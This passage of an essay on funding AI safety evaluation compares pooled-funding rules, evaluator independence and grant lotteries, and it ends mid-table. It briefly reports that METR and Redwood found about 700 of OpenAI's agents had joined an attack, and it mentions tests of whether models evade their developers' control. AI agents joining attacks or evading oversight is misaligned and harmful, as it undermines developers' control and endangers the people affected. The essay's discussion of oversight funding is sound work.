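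Paying auditors independently also does little good if the audit covers the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed audit system could miss the most serious risks and protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, however independent the auditors were.

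In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the centre adds that even skilled assessors struggle to build tests that measure what they intend to measure, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. This gives whoever sets the scope a great deal of power. The Health Effects Institute leaves that decision to scientists whom neither side employs, and a clearinghouse could do the same. (The centre itself gets money from a pool, Humanity AI.)

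### Evaluators with the same donors and friends

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that evaluators are independent even when they refuse the labs' money. He found that many of the 12 organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum share donors, board members and former employers with one another and with the labs. The head of one, Guidelight, previously worked at OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that pay for the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust a similar arrangement between oil companies and the groups that judge them.

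Some of the largest funders have financial ties to AI labs. Jaan Tallinn, who provides much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, led an early investment round in Anthropic in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, and Eric Schmidt also invested in that round. METR has received money through Tallinn's fund and from Schmidt's organisation, and Coefficient Giving supports Redwood. An evaluator that loses one of these funders has few others of similar size to approach.

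The evaluators could answer that people with no connection to the labs rarely know enough to assess them. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses the safety of complex systems, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. The Gujarat audits provide a better answer. Auditors there had much stronger conflicts of interest because their clients paid them directly, but the same firms became more honest when someone else assigned and checked their work. This suggests that changing the system is more useful than searching for people without any ties.

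But Gujarat's colleges could check an auditor against a meter, and nothing as reliable exists for AI. The answer also doesn't address Bak-Coleman's point about public trust. He applies a test from METR's own policy, based on whether a reasonable outsider who knew all about the conflicts would trust an assessment materially less. Such an outsider could trust it less even if every finding were correct.

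His evidence shows connections but doesn't show that they changed any findings. METR and Redwood reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack, a finding that reflected badly on the company. But this is only one report, and a donor who owned shares in Anthropic would have had no financial reason to object to it. If investments do affect evaluators, we should expect evaluators whose donors own Anthropic shares to treat Anthropic more gently than its rivals.

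Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia that compared two credit rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, while investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Nobody appears to have made such a comparison for AI evaluators, who may not yet have published enough comparable reports.

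### When donations depend on AI share prices

The donors' ties to AI companies may soon become stronger. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he says is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. This projection covers all causes, not just AI safety, and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public so that early investors and employees can sell their shares.

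An evaluator paid with this money would depend on the success of the companies it assesses, even if it had no direct financial dealings with them. A single report is unlikely to move a share price enough to affect next year's grants. But a long run of bad findings, or a law that slowed the companies down, could shrink the budgets of evaluators and advocacy groups across the field just when the public most needed their work.

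Having many contributors normally protects a pool against such losses, because they rarely all cut their gifts at once. Suppose ten donors each give $1 million a year, and each has a 20% chance of halving the gift next year. If their finances are unrelated, the chance that all ten halve their gifts, cutting the pool from $10 million to $5 million, is about one in ten million. If they all hold shares in the same few AI companies and cut back together when prices fall, that chance is one in five.

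Some of this dependence already exists. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also builds advanced AI models. Donors can reduce it by selling their shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere before they promise grants. Berger's projection suggests that selling will become easier if the companies go public, although a donor who expects the price to rise may prefer to wait.

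METR has some protection because its donors include a British government body and the Pew Charitable Trusts, whose endowment comes from an old oil fortune. A pool could add more protection by collecting several years' money before making its first grant, so that a fall in AI shares would not interrupt an evaluation already under way.

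## Rules that combine the contributors' judgements

Contributors to a pool often disagree about which work deserves money, and even when they agree, each may hope that another will pay. Suppose two foundations have $1 million each. Both want a $1 million testing centre, and each has a favourite project that the other doesn't care about. If one foundation pays for the centre, the other benefits from it and can still spend its $1 million on its favourite project. Each does better by letting the other pay, but if both wait for the other to pay, nobody builds the centre.

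Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called this the "giver's dilemma" in 2014. GiveWell was recommending the same charities to thousands of small donors and to Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and each side could reasonably leave the funding to the other. An assurance contract can solve the problem for one project with a known price, but contributors considering a hundred applications need a rule that covers all of them.

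### When any one contributor can go ahead

Contributors acting separately can also fund things that most of them think harmful. Suppose five foundations are each considering a grant to publish a detailed study of how AI could help someone make a pathogen. All five want what is best for the public, but the study would do more harm than good. Each foundation estimates the study's value separately, and some estimates are too high. If the most optimistic foundation thinks the study is worthwhile, it pays for it, whatever the other four believe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

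In their model, each funder's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If a project's true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single funder would approve it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one funder approves it is 50% with four funders and 82% with ten.

The table applies the model to a pool of five funders that can require more than one of them to approve a project. The harmful project is the one just described, and the good project's value is as far above zero as the harmful project's value is below it.

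| Approvals needed out of five | Chance that the harmful project gets money | Chance that the good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58% | Almost 100% |
| Two | 18% | Almost 100% |
| Three | 3% | 97% |
| Five | Almost 0% | 42% |

If all five contributors must approve, any one of them can block a good project. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and cite the UN Security Council, where a single permanent member can veto a resolution. In this model, requiring one more supporter removes most of the danger and has almost no downside.

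Funders can also protect themselves without a pool by raising their own standards. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best standard for a case in which projects are as likely to be harmful as good and their true values vary as much as funders' errors in rating them. A lone funder should approve any project it rates above zero, while each of four funders should approve only projects it rates above 1, where 1 is the standard deviation of the errors. Raising the four funders' standard from zero to 1 cuts the chance that the harmful project gets funded from 50% to 9%, and the good one still gets funded 94% of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues against treating the curse as a flaw that affects every kind of decision-maker.

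These results depend on funders making independent mistakes. Many of AI safety's donors and evaluators share friends and former employers, so they may share mistakes too. If four of the five funders share a false assumption that makes the good project look as bad as the harmful one, the good project gets money only 10% of the time under majority rule, but 92% of the time when one approval is enough.

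Bostrom and colleagues discuss a dissenter of this kind, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to the group might not have improved history overall, but they reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that past societies discouraged dissent too much for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses the concession against them. Chad Griffin's lawsuit over same-sex marriage in California is a similar case from philanthropy, since it succeeded after nine allied groups had opposed it.

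The model also assumes that everyone wants the best outcome for the public. Four labs voting on a test that might embarrass them all could reject it even if they judged its public value correctly. Bostrom and colleagues consider extending the vote to everyone the decision affects, which in a funding pool would include people who contribute no money.

A joint decision makes most sense when a mistake, such as publishing dangerous details, would be impossible to undo. If the worst outcome is a wasted $200,000, the pool can afford to let one contributor back an idea that the others dislike.

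### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund leans towards letting one person decide. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed its S-process, short for simulation process, according to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. Recommenders read the applications and estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each group. The funder indicates in a similar way how much to rely on each recommender. An algorithm then gives the recommenders turns, and each turn's money goes wherever that recommender values it most (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

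In an invented example, Anna and Ben take turns directing $100,000 at a time, for a total of $300,000 each. Each group can use up to $300,000, and the table lists the value of its first, second and third $100,000.

| | Testing group | Policy group | Protest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10, 8, 7 | 6, 5, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 9, 7, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 5, 2 |

Anna goes first and gives $100,000 to the testing group. Ben values a second $100,000 for that group at 7 and a first $100,000 for the protest group at 8, so he funds the protest group. Anna then adds to the testing group, and Ben completes its budget. Next, Anna funds the policy group and Ben funds the protest group again. The testing group ends up with $300,000, the protest group with $200,000 and the policy group with $100,000.

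Anna's zeros for the protest group have the same effect on the turns whether she thinks the group is useless or dangerous. Her objection affects the grant only if she persuades Ben, or if the funder relies less on him or overrules it.

Ben can also exploit Anna. If he claims that the testing group is worthless, she pays for all of it herself and has nothing left for the policy group. Ben can then put his whole $300,000 into the protest group and still get the testing he wanted. He gains 2 points by his own values, while Anna loses 6. This is the giver's dilemma again, except that Ben hides his interest instead of delaying his payment.

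Applicants have an incentive to ask for too much. Suppose a recommender values a group's first dollar at 10, and the value falls in a straight line to zero at the last dollar the group can use. The recommender stops giving the group money when the value reaches 5, because other groups then look better. A group that says it can use $200,000 gets $100,000. If it says $400,000 and the recommender believes it, it gets $200,000.

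### What happened in recent rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommended grants, well above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected. Twelve recommenders worked in three tracks, but Tallinn was the only funder, so the round combined several people's judgements about how to give away one person's money. A round in late 2023 was closer to a shared pool because it had two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute.

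The Freedom Track, which looks for ways to keep AI from concentrating authority, had three recommenders. They directed $13.99 million, almost as much as the six recommenders in the Main Track. The fund had planned on $2 million to $4 million for the Freedom Track. The Fairness Track also had three recommenders, who directed $1.8 million.

Some large grants came almost entirely from one track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, was to receive $1,607,000, of which the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000. This does not necessarily mean that a few enthusiasts overruled everyone else. Two of the Main Track's recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run the institute, so they presumably had to leave the decision to others. A low figure can also mean that a recommender liked a group but saw that someone else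 had already funded it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the method to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund, rather than those that excite every recommender, according to a summary of its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. The 2025 round offset this a little by adding a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's valuations. The simulated recommender directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. For the research group FAR AI, the three tracks recommended $243,000 between them, and the simulated recommender added $676,000.

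About $9.7 million of the 2025 total consisted of pledges to match outside donations, so recipients had to raise money elsewhere to collect it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists groups that the fund's recommenders would have supported with more money. Other donors could use that list without joining anything.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, including new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who has been a recommender four times, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that recommenders faced over 200 applications even after an initial filter, and that the fund asked each of them for about 30 hours of work, including meetings. That allows about nine minutes per application. He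 spent more time than the fund asked for and still felt rushed. After earlier rounds, Mowshowitz (2025) had written in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that relying heavily on rules of thumb was inevitable. With so little time, groups that recommenders already know have an advantage, however carefully the algorithm divides the money.

Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in July 2026, extends the S-process to many funders. Its first round was expected to distribute about $20 million, and anyone giving at least $100,000 that year could take part. The people who assess applications can skip subjects they don't know, which should ease the time problem. According to its announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, the platform also adds a rule that funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one is giving away $3 million in total and another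 $1 million, they pay $300,000 and $100,000 towards a $400,000 project.

Sharing costs this way reduces the penalty for admitting that you like a project others also like, but a funder who hides an interest still pays nothing towards that project. Mowshowitz reports Habryka's view that the system is imperfect but good enough for people to play honestly, and adds that anyone gaming it would be easy to spot. That seems plausible among a few dozen people who know one another, but less so for companies that can hire someone to find the best strategy. Mowshowitz is also one of the platform's assessors, who receive 2% of the money that goes through them.

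### Quadratic funding and the price of allies

The S-process divides money that funders have already decided to give away. Quadratic funding also tries to make them give more. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed it for sponsors who want to support public goods but don't know which ones people value. Contributors give to the projects they like, and each project receives:

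(√first gift + √second gift + √third gift + …)²

A sponsor pays the difference between this sum and what the contributors gave, as *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) explains.

| Gifts to a project | Contributors give | Sponsor adds | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of $9 | $9 | Nothing | $9 |
| Nine of $1 | $9 | $72 | $81 |
| One of $8 | $8 | Nothing | $8 |
| Four of $2 | $8 | $24 | $32 |

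The formula offsets free riding. When nine people have given $1 each, one more cent from any of them raises the project's total by about nine cents. Each person therefore keeps giving until another dollar for the project is worth only a ninth of a dollar to them. At that point another dollar is worth $1 to the nine together, which is what it costs, so the project has the right amount of money. A lone donor gets no match because nobody else is free riding on the gift.

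In the earlier contribution game, every dollar in the pool was worth $0.40 to each of four labs. If all four give equally under quadratic funding, one more dollar from a lab adds $4 to the pool and returns $1.60 to that lab, which is more than it gave. But if the other three give nothing, a lab's dollar gets no match and still returns only $0.40. It is therefore still an equilibrium for all four to give nothing, though a fragile one, because even a tiny gift from one lab gives the others a very large match on their first dollars.

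The match can also get expensive. If each lab gives its full $10 million, the sponsor owes $120 million. A sponsor with less money has to scale the matches down, and then the proof that each project gets the right amount no longer applies.

Buterin and colleagues assume that the organiser can tell contributors apart and, in their proof, that each contributor acts alone. The table shows what happens when these assumptions fail. A person who gives $8 openly raises $8 for the project, but can raise $32 by splitting the same $8 equally among four allies who contribute it for them. In general, splitting a sum equally among *n* people multiplies what the project receives by *n*.

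Labs could exploit the matching formula by coordinating their contributions, even though they are too well known to hide who they are. Suppose each of four labs wants $1 million worth of research that is useful mainly to itself. If each pays only for its own project, no project gets a match. If each instead puts $250,000 into each of the four projects, every project receives $4 million, and the sponsor pays $12 million in total for work with little public value. Four companies can make such a deal in one meeting, and each can check that the others kept to it.

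If 1,000 of a lab's employees each give $100 to a project the lab favours, the formula awards the project $100 million. The employees may all sincerely believe in the project, so an organiser couldn't easily say that they had done anything wrong.

The longest real-world test of quadratic funding is Gitcoin, a platform that has used it since 2019 to distribute tens of millions of dollars, mostly for open-source software connected with Ethereum. Gitcoin showed that thousands of people will make small gifts when a match is available. But some people opened many accounts to multiply the match, and others had a private reason to give, because some projects rewarded past donors with free digital tokens. Gitcoin responded by looking for suspicious accounts and giving more weight to contributors who could prove they were real people.

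Proof of identity doesn't stop real people from colluding, so other fixes reduce the match for contributors who act alike. The match is calculated from pairs of contributors. Four allies who give $2 each make six pairs, and each pair adds $4 to the match, so the sponsor pays $24. Buterin proposed in 2019 that a pair should earn less the more often its members support the same projects. In *Beyond Collusion Resistance* (2022), Joel Miller, Glen Weyl and Leon Erichsen suggested discounting gifts from people who belong to the same social groups, and Gitcoin later adopted a version of this idea.

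These repairs suit large groups of strangers, whose agreement is some evidence of a project's value. Four labs make only six pairs, all from the same industry, and they would support many of the same safety projects without colluding. A discount large enough to stop collusion would also remove most of the reward for agreeing. Quadratic funding would fit better if members of the public or hundreds of researchers made the gifts and the labs only supplied the matching money.

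### The Nash product rule

In 2017, more than 10 million Italian taxpayers chose where 0.5% of their income tax should go, and the scheme paid out over €300 million. Each could name only one organisation, though most would presumably have been happy with several. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) uses the scheme to explain what donors lose by choosing separately.

Suppose one donor approves of projects X and Z, another approves of Y and Z, and each has $1. If they choose separately, they may fund X and Y, and each donor sees only $1 go to a project they approve of. The Nash product rule adds up the money going to each donor's approved projects, multiplies the donors' totals together, and picks the allocation with the largest product. Funding X and Y gives 1 × 1 = 1, while putting the whole $2 into Z gives 2 × 2 = 4, the highest possible. Both donors get twice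 as much approved spending without paying more. A donor who gives $3 counts as three donors who give $1 each.

A rule that maximised the sum of the donors' totals would also choose Z here, but it would treat minorities badly. If nine donors approve only of project A and a tenth only of B, it would give all $10 to A, and the tenth donor would have no reason to pay in. Maximising the product instead would give $9 to A and $1 to B.

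Brandl and colleagues prove that, under this rule, each additional dollar a donor pays in raises spending on that donor's approved projects by at least a dollar. The rule also never spends a donor's money on a project that donor rejects. It is efficient, meaning that no other allocation would make one donor better off without making another worse off. They know of no other efficient rule that has the first property for any number of projects.

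The promises are weaker when donors care how much good a project does, and not only whether it is acceptable. An honest donor can then lose by joining. Suppose one donor thinks a dollar does twice as much good at X as at P, the other approves only of P, and each has $1. The rule puts both dollars into P, which is worth 2 to the first donor. If she had stayed out and funded X while the other donor funded P, she would have had 3 (2 from X and 1 from P).

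She can also get her 3 while staying in the pool, by claiming that P is worthless. The rule then gives $1 to each project. Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that donors can gain by pretending to dislike popular projects, as Ben did with the testing group. They cite Aanund Hylland's theorem that every efficient rule has this weakness unless it lets one person decide everything.

The rule also does little about free riding. Brandl and colleagues assume that donors have already set the money aside for good causes, or have an unattractive alternative such as paying more tax, but a lab can keep its money. If a lab values a dollar of safety research at $0.40, a guarantee that its dollar will buy at least a dollar of approved research doesn't make contributing worthwhile.

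Foundations that have already set money aside can use the rule without handing that money over. Each can first divide its budget evenly among the projects it approves, then divide it again in proportion to the total each of those projects received from all donors. In the example with X, Y and Z, Z gets $1 at first, then $1.33, $1.60, $1.78 and $1.88 as the donors repeat the second step, and the amount approaches $2. Humanity AI's foundations, which make most of their grants separately, could coordinate this way while keeping their own boards and budgets.

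Brandl and colleagues note that Coefficient Giving had asked academics for ways philanthropic organisations could coordinate their giving. They argue for the Nash rule using proofs, and they still hoped someone would implement it.

A later paper, *Balanced Donor Coordination* (2023) by Felix Brandt, Matthias Greger, Erel Segal-Halevi and Warut Suksompong, shows that under different preferences, neither a single donor nor a group of donors can gain by lying. It assumes that each donor wants a certain balance between projects and is only as satisfied as the most underfunded one allows. Suppose one donor wants X and Z funded equally, another wants Y and Z funded equally, and each gives $1. The best division gives each project about $0.67. If the donors acted separately, each would split the dollar evenly, and X and Y would get only $0.50 each. The assumption fits a donor who thinks safety tests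 are useless unless someone also presses labs to act on the results, but not one who sees two testing groups as substitutes.

### One disagreement under four rules

Four contributors have $1 million each. Three want to fund only a test of whether criminals could misuse AI models. The fourth wants to fund only a test of whether models evade their developers' control. Both tests could use any amount of money.

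| Rule | Misuse test receives | Control test receives |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on the whole pool | $4 million | Nothing |
| S-process | $3 million | $1 million |
| Nash product rule | $3 million | $1 million |
| Quadratic funding | $9 million, including $6 million from a sponsor | $1 million |

The fourth contributor has no reason to join a pool that decides by majority vote. Under the other three rules it keeps control of its own $1 million, but under quadratic funding all of the sponsor's money goes to the majority's choice. That is a drawback if a lone contributor may have noticed a danger the others missed.

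Only quadratic funding raises the return on a lab's own dollar, because it alone adds outside money to each gift. A government or foundation could get some of the same effect by adding an ordinary dollar-for-dollar match to the S-process or the Nash rule. A lab would then gain nothing from splitting its gift among allies.

The rules also differ in how much harm collusion can do. Under the S-process or the Nash rule, contributors who coordinate their lies can make others pay more than their share for a project they all favour, but the others still get something they wanted. Under quadratic funding, colluding labs can take the sponsor's money for projects that nobody else values, until the matching fund runs out. For a pool with a handful of corporate contributors, that risk seems to outweigh quadratic funding's stronger incentive to give.

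Choosing between the S-process and the Nash rule is harder, because nobody appears to have tried both on the same applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could do this with little extra work, since its recommenders already enter numerical values for each group. It could run the values from a past round through the Nash rule and ask the recommenders whether they prefer the resulting list of grants or the one from the S-process. They might enter different values if they knew the Nash rule would decide the grants, but the comparison would still show how much the two lists differ.

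None of these three rules stops the fourth contributor from paying for work that the other three consider dangerous. A pool could require a second supporter for each grant, which cut the chance of a harmful grant from 58% to 18% in the five-funder model. But if only other labs could provide that support, three labs could block any test they feared. The support could instead come from scientists who don't work for any contributor, like those who choose studies for the Health Effects Institute.

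## Rules that reduce competition among applicants

A pool that can fund only one in ten applications must reject the rest, but its rules affect how much time and money applicants spend before they learn the result. An allocator can stop rewarding extra polish, hold fewer contests, pay only for finished work or let groups divide the money among themselves. Each option has a drawback, usually that the allocator is less able to pick the best work. Most trials of these rules come from science funding and global health, where applicants campaign against one another less often than AI advocacy groups do.

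### Drawing lots among good applications

In an ordinary grant round, applicants with a good proposal can still benefit from another week of work because it may move them ahead of a rival. If the allocator instead draws lots among all proposals that meet a quality threshold, applicants still have to reach the threshold, but improving a proposal further doesn't raise its chance of being funded.

Competing to clear the bar can still be expensive. Suppose six of ten groups clear it, and a lottery among the six awards one grant with a private stake of $200,000. Clearing the bar is then worth about $33,000, so a group unsure of clearing it might spend more than the $18,000 each group spends on the same stake in Tullock's contest. A lottery reduces spending most when applicants can tell beforehand what the bar requires.

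The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the number of applicants rose by about 70%, and around 60% clear the bar in each round. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, used two of the academy's fellowships as a comparison and found about 500 more applicants a year after the switch. (Emond works for the academy.)

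With 70% more applicants, each would have to spend about 41% less time on proposals for the total time to stay the same. The academy's announcement doesn't include figures for applicants' time. The academy reports that the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of applications also rose by six percentage points, so the change came mainly from who applied, not from the draw. For an AI pool, this suggests a lottery might attract groups that now assume they lack the right connections. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to judge the research.

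New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 to award Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 for unconventional health research. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) report in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* that the scheme received 394 applications up to 2019. Panels screened out 308, and 56 of the remaining 86 won grants. In 2016 and 2018, every application that passed screening was funded. The panels therefore did most of the selecting, which may be why 75% of applicants surveyed said the lottery made no difference to the time they spent on their applications, and only 16% said they spent less.

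In the same survey, 63% of applicants accepted the lottery for these grants, but 40% would accept it for other kinds of grants. Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, 78% of winners approved of the lottery, compared with 44% of those the panels had turned down.

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) draws lots only to decide close calls. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a statistical model that estimates each proposal's rank and the range of ranks it could plausibly have. The budget sets a provisional funding line. SNSF funds proposals whose range lies entirely above the line, rejects those whose range lies entirely below it, and draws lots among the rest. An official takes numbered capsules from a clear bowl while someone films the draw, according to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*.

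Few proposals to the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) are decided by drawing lots. In March 2021 the draw affected 9 of 278 proposals in mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering. CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), which the SNSF commissioned, found that an average of 6% of proposals entered the draw, ranging from 0% to 12% across schemes. Some panel members believed that luck decided a quarter to a third of grants, and a minority thought that panels shirked their responsibility by drawing lots.

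A lottery this small does little harm to selection quality, but it also does little to reduce competition. Applicants can't know beforehand that their proposals will land near the cutoff, so they have almost as much reason to polish them as they would without a lottery. The Swiss lottery mainly saves the panel from having to invent reasons for choosing between two equal proposals.

A German foundation that supports innovation in university teaching held a lottery before peer review. Applicants to its Freiraum programme in 2024 first sent no more than 1,500 characters, about a third of a page. The foundation received 6,033 of these, drew 500 at random and invited only those applicants to write full proposals. Reviewers then chose 152 projects. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that applying, reviewing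 and administration cost €4.2 million, 68% less than the €13.1 million they would have cost if everyone who wanted to had written a full proposal.

The larger figure comes from a simulation based on what applicants said they would have done. An ordinary shortlist would also have saved some of that money, but no other trial described here comes close to this saving, because the draw happened before the expensive work. The drawback was that over 90% of the ideas dropped out before anyone judged them. Applicants were evenly split on whether they preferred this system, though reviewers found the proposals about as good as they had expected.

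### What a draw throws away

If reviewers' scores contain any information about quality, a lottery wastes some of it. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) tested this on 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had filled a few extra places each year from these papers, choosing those with the best average scores would have selected papers that ranked 6.6 to 10.7 percentile points higher in later citations than papers drawn at random. The gain was largest when there were fewest extra places.

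The comparison is unusually close to AI safety because many of the same researchers publish there. But the random draw in Wang's test included every rejected paper, however weak, whereas funders draw only among proposals that passed a bar. Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a safety method works, and an even poorer measure of whether an advocacy campaign does.

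Wang also tested whether one enthusiastic reviewer sees something the others miss. Papers with a single unusually high score received about as many citations on average as papers drawn at random. This is weak evidence against the S-process's practice of favouring projects that excite at least one recommender, because the practice is meant to find rare breakthroughs, which average citations may not capture.

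Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, object to uniform draws on principle. Suppose proposals need a score of 5 to enter the draw, and every reviewer gives one proposal an 8 or 9 and another a 5 or 6. A uniform draw gives both the same chance of funding, even though every reviewer scored the first one higher. They would rule out any draw that can fund a clearly weaker proposal while rejecting a clearly stronger one.

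They also prove that an allocator that can assign a probability to every possible outcome never needs to draw lots, because some fixed choice does at least as well on average. The Swiss funder's model supplies such probabilities, so drawing lots doesn't improve the expected quality of what it funds. Randomising makes sense when the allocator can't say how likely each proposal is to be the better one. If two proposals with overlapping scores compete for one grant, a fixed rule may always pick the worse one, while a coin toss has an even chance of picking the better one, whichever it is.

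The SNSF gives another reason for using lotteries, which doesn't depend on expected quality. Panel members may fall back on prejudice when they have to choose between nearly equal proposals, and a random draw avoids this. Funders can address both arguments by funding the clear winners and drawing lots only among proposals whose scores overlap. The European University Association takes a similar view. Science|Business' *Commission will test lotteries to award funds* quotes the association's deputy director for research, who wants the European Commission to use draws only when equally excellent proposals are tied at the funding cutoff.

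In an AI pool, the allocator should also check proposals separately for potential harm before the draw, because a study that could help someone make a pathogen might be excellent science and pass any ordinary quality review.

### Longer grants and fixed shares

A pool that awards five-year grants holds one contest instead of five, which should reduce the total effort applicants put into competing. In practice, effort rises more slowly than the size of the grant. Australian researchers spent about five times as long on grants that were about nine times as large. The simple contest model, by contrast, predicts no saving. In that model, ten groups competing for $1 million every year spend $4.5 million over five years, and ten groups competing once for a five-year grant of $5 million spend the same, because the prize is five times as large.

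Longer grants may also lead to better work. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that, in the period they studied, funded biologists for five years at a time and tolerated early failures. Those biologists produced nearly twice as many papers among the most cited 1% as similarly accomplished scientists with ordinary government grants, but also more flops. The institute also picked people for their promise and gave them unusual freedom, so the difference can't be attributed to grant length alone. A long grant also lets an advocacy group admit a mistake without immediately endangering its payroll, which was the problem in Goma.

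Longer grants leave fewer openings for newcomers. A pool that funds 20 groups at a time has 20 places to offer each year if grants last one year, but only four if they last five years and end at different times. If half of those four go to groups that already had them, two are left for everyone else. This could be a serious loss in AI policy, where a group founded last year may understand the newest models best. Even so, from October 2026 UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, is putting more of its money for government priorities into larger and longer grants to reduce the burden on applicants.

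An allocator can remove competition among applicants by giving every qualified group a fixed share, either the same amount or a set percentage of its budget. In 2009 Richard Gordon and Bryan Poulin calculated that preparing an application to Canada's natural sciences council and having it rejected cost C$40,000, more than giving every qualified researcher an average grant of C$30,000. A reply by Roorda in the same journal put the cost at less than 5% of such a grant. The estimates differ so much mainly because there is no agreed way to value researchers' time.

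Even if Gordon and Poulin were right, the people running a pool would still have to decide who qualifies. If every group gets an equal share, a group can double its income by splitting in two. If shares are based on existing budgets, the largest groups stay largest, and a group that has stopped doing useful work still gets its money as long as it keeps its staff.

### Paying for finished work

An allocator can also wait and pay for work that has already succeeded, which spares it from guessing which proposals will work. Groups then compete by doing research, which is more useful than writing persuasive proposals. However, several groups may do the same research, and only one may be paid.

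Payment after results puts the risk on applicants, which favours universities and labs over small non-profits, whatever the quality of their ideas. Suppose a new test for deceptive models costs $200,000 to develop and has a one-in-four chance of working. The reward must be at least $800,000 for the attempt to break even on average. A foundation that backs ten such attempts can be fairly confident that at least one will succeed, but a group with $300,000 in the bank can afford only one and has a 75% chance of losing two thirds of its reserves.

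Investors can carry the risk instead. In the English city of Peterborough, investors put up £5 million from 2010 so that charities helping men leaving prison after short sentences didn't have to wait for results to get funding. Reconvictions were 9% lower than among similar prisoners elsewhere, and the investors got their money back with a return of about 3% a year. The scheme worked because courts record convictions, and few outcomes in AI safety are as easy to count.

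Optimism, which runs a network built on Ethereum, has rewarded past contributions to open software since 2021. In its third round, roughly 150 voters faced more than 600 projects, far too many for any of them to examine properly. Allocators who reward past work still have to judge it, and those short of time tend to favor names they know.

Rewarding groups for results is close to useless in advocacy. A law may pass because of one group's work, ten groups' work, or a scandal in the month before the vote. A reward would also give every group a reason to claim the credit, which allies already fight over. Most American states also forbid paying lobbyists based on results.

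### Letting the groups divide the money

Groups in the same field often know one another's work better than any committee does, but each has an incentive to skew its assessments to get more of the money. *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008) presents rules that use the groups' knowledge while removing that incentive. Each group reports only how much the others deserve relative to one another, and its report can't change its own share. If all the reports are consistent with a single division, the rule produces that division.

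de Clippel, Moulin and colleagues (2006), in a working paper with the same title, give the formula. For four groups, A, B, C and D, the allocator splits the money into four equal parts. Each group takes a turn as the one that gets whatever is left of a part after the other three have received their shares. In the part where C takes the remainder, B's share is:

1 ÷ (1 + C's merit relative to B + A's merit relative to B + D's merit relative to B)

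The allocator averages A's and D's opinions on how C compares with B. It uses D's opinion for A and A's opinion for D. Neither B nor C influences B's share, so C, which receives the remainder, can't increase its own share by criticizing B.

If all four groups rate the others equally, every term is 1 and each group gets a quarter. If A instead reports that B deserves twice as much as C or D, then in the part where C takes the remainder, the sum becomes 1 + 0.75 + 1 + 0.5 and B's share rises from 25% to 31%. The table adds up the four parts for a pool of $1 million.

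| Reports | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates the others equally | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
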